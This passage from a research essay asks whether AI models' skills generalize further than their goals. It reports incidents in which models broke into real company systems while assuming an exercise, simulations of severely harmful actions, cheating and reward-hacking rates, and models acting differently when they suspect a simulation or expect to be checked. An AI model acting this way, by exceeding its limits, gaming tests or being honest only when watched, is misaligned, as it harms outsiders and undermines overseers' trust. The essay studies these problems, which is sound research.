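Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief therefore explains more of its behavior than of Mythos 5's. Anthropic still considers the behavior reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

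Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task. Whether they pursued the wrong goal depends on what the intended goal included. They were still pursuing it if it was only to find the secret, but they had lost an essential part of it if it also included not harming outsiders.

We can't use the incidents to estimate how often skills persist when such limits fail, because Anthropic found them by searching for cases where a model had reached real systems. A less skilled model might have been just as reckless but failed to break in, and the search would have missed it. Simulations based on the incidents are more useful for comparing models. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. This suggests that the problem doesn't have to get worse as models advance. But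 the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

### Skill and cheating

If skill and fidelity to the task can vary independently, developers may be able to improve one without the other. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, the trait-trained model solved more software problems than the standard one and cheated less, so greater skill doesn't have to make a model less faithful to its task.

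Cheating is harder to compare between unrelated models, because a cheating rate partly measures skill. A model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat, and one that can't find a way to cheat won't cheat. Suppose one model solves 95 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on 20 percent of the rest, so its overall cheating rate is 1 percent. Another solves 20 percent honestly and cheats on 75 percent of the rest, so its rate is 60 percent. The second model's overall rate is 60 times as high, but on the tasks the models don't solve honestly, it is less than four times as likely to cheat.

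One way around this is to use tasks that no model can solve honestly, like the impossible programming tasks in OpenAI's experiments. Every model then has the same incentive to cheat. A tester would also have to show each model a way to cheat, so that a model that merely failed to find one wasn't counted as honest.

Recent releases don't show a single trend either. Højmark and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate the evaluation group METR had detected in any public model on one of its setups. But in Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.

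The most direct evidence that skill and cheating can be separated comes from removing part of a model. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating during training. When it caught an attempt, they let that attempt change only a designated set of the model's parameters, and removed those parameters after training. The models still learned the intended task and cheated less, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect. So far, this has worked in small models with simple monitors. In a larger model, cheating may draw on the same abilities as honest work, which would make it harder to remove the cheating without losing those abilities.

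### Two declines on one scale

None of these studies uses a single scale to measure how much of a model's skill and how much of its pursuit of the intended goal survive the same changes of situation. Hägele and colleagues' measurements of scattered errors don't do this either.

The trait-training experiment provides something like half of the comparison. Training raised the model's score by 20.1 points on conversations like those in its lessons and by 9.1 points on the outside evaluations. We could define

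share retained = gain in unfamiliar situations ÷ gain in familiar ones

which gives about 45 percent for good behavior. This is only a rough figure, because a point on one evaluation may not be equivalent to a point on another.

Researchers could test whether skills generalize further than goals by training a model on both a skill and a standard of conduct, such as repairing software and reporting honestly on the repairs. They would then move the model to unfamiliar programming languages, customers and kinds of software, and measure what share of each gain it kept. If it kept 70 percent of its gain in repairing software but 45 percent of its gain in honesty, that would support the claim that skills generalize further for those changes. In some cases, the model would have to believe that nobody would check its reports. Otherwise, a reward-seeking model might report honestly only because it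 expected to be checked, and so appear to have kept all of its honesty.
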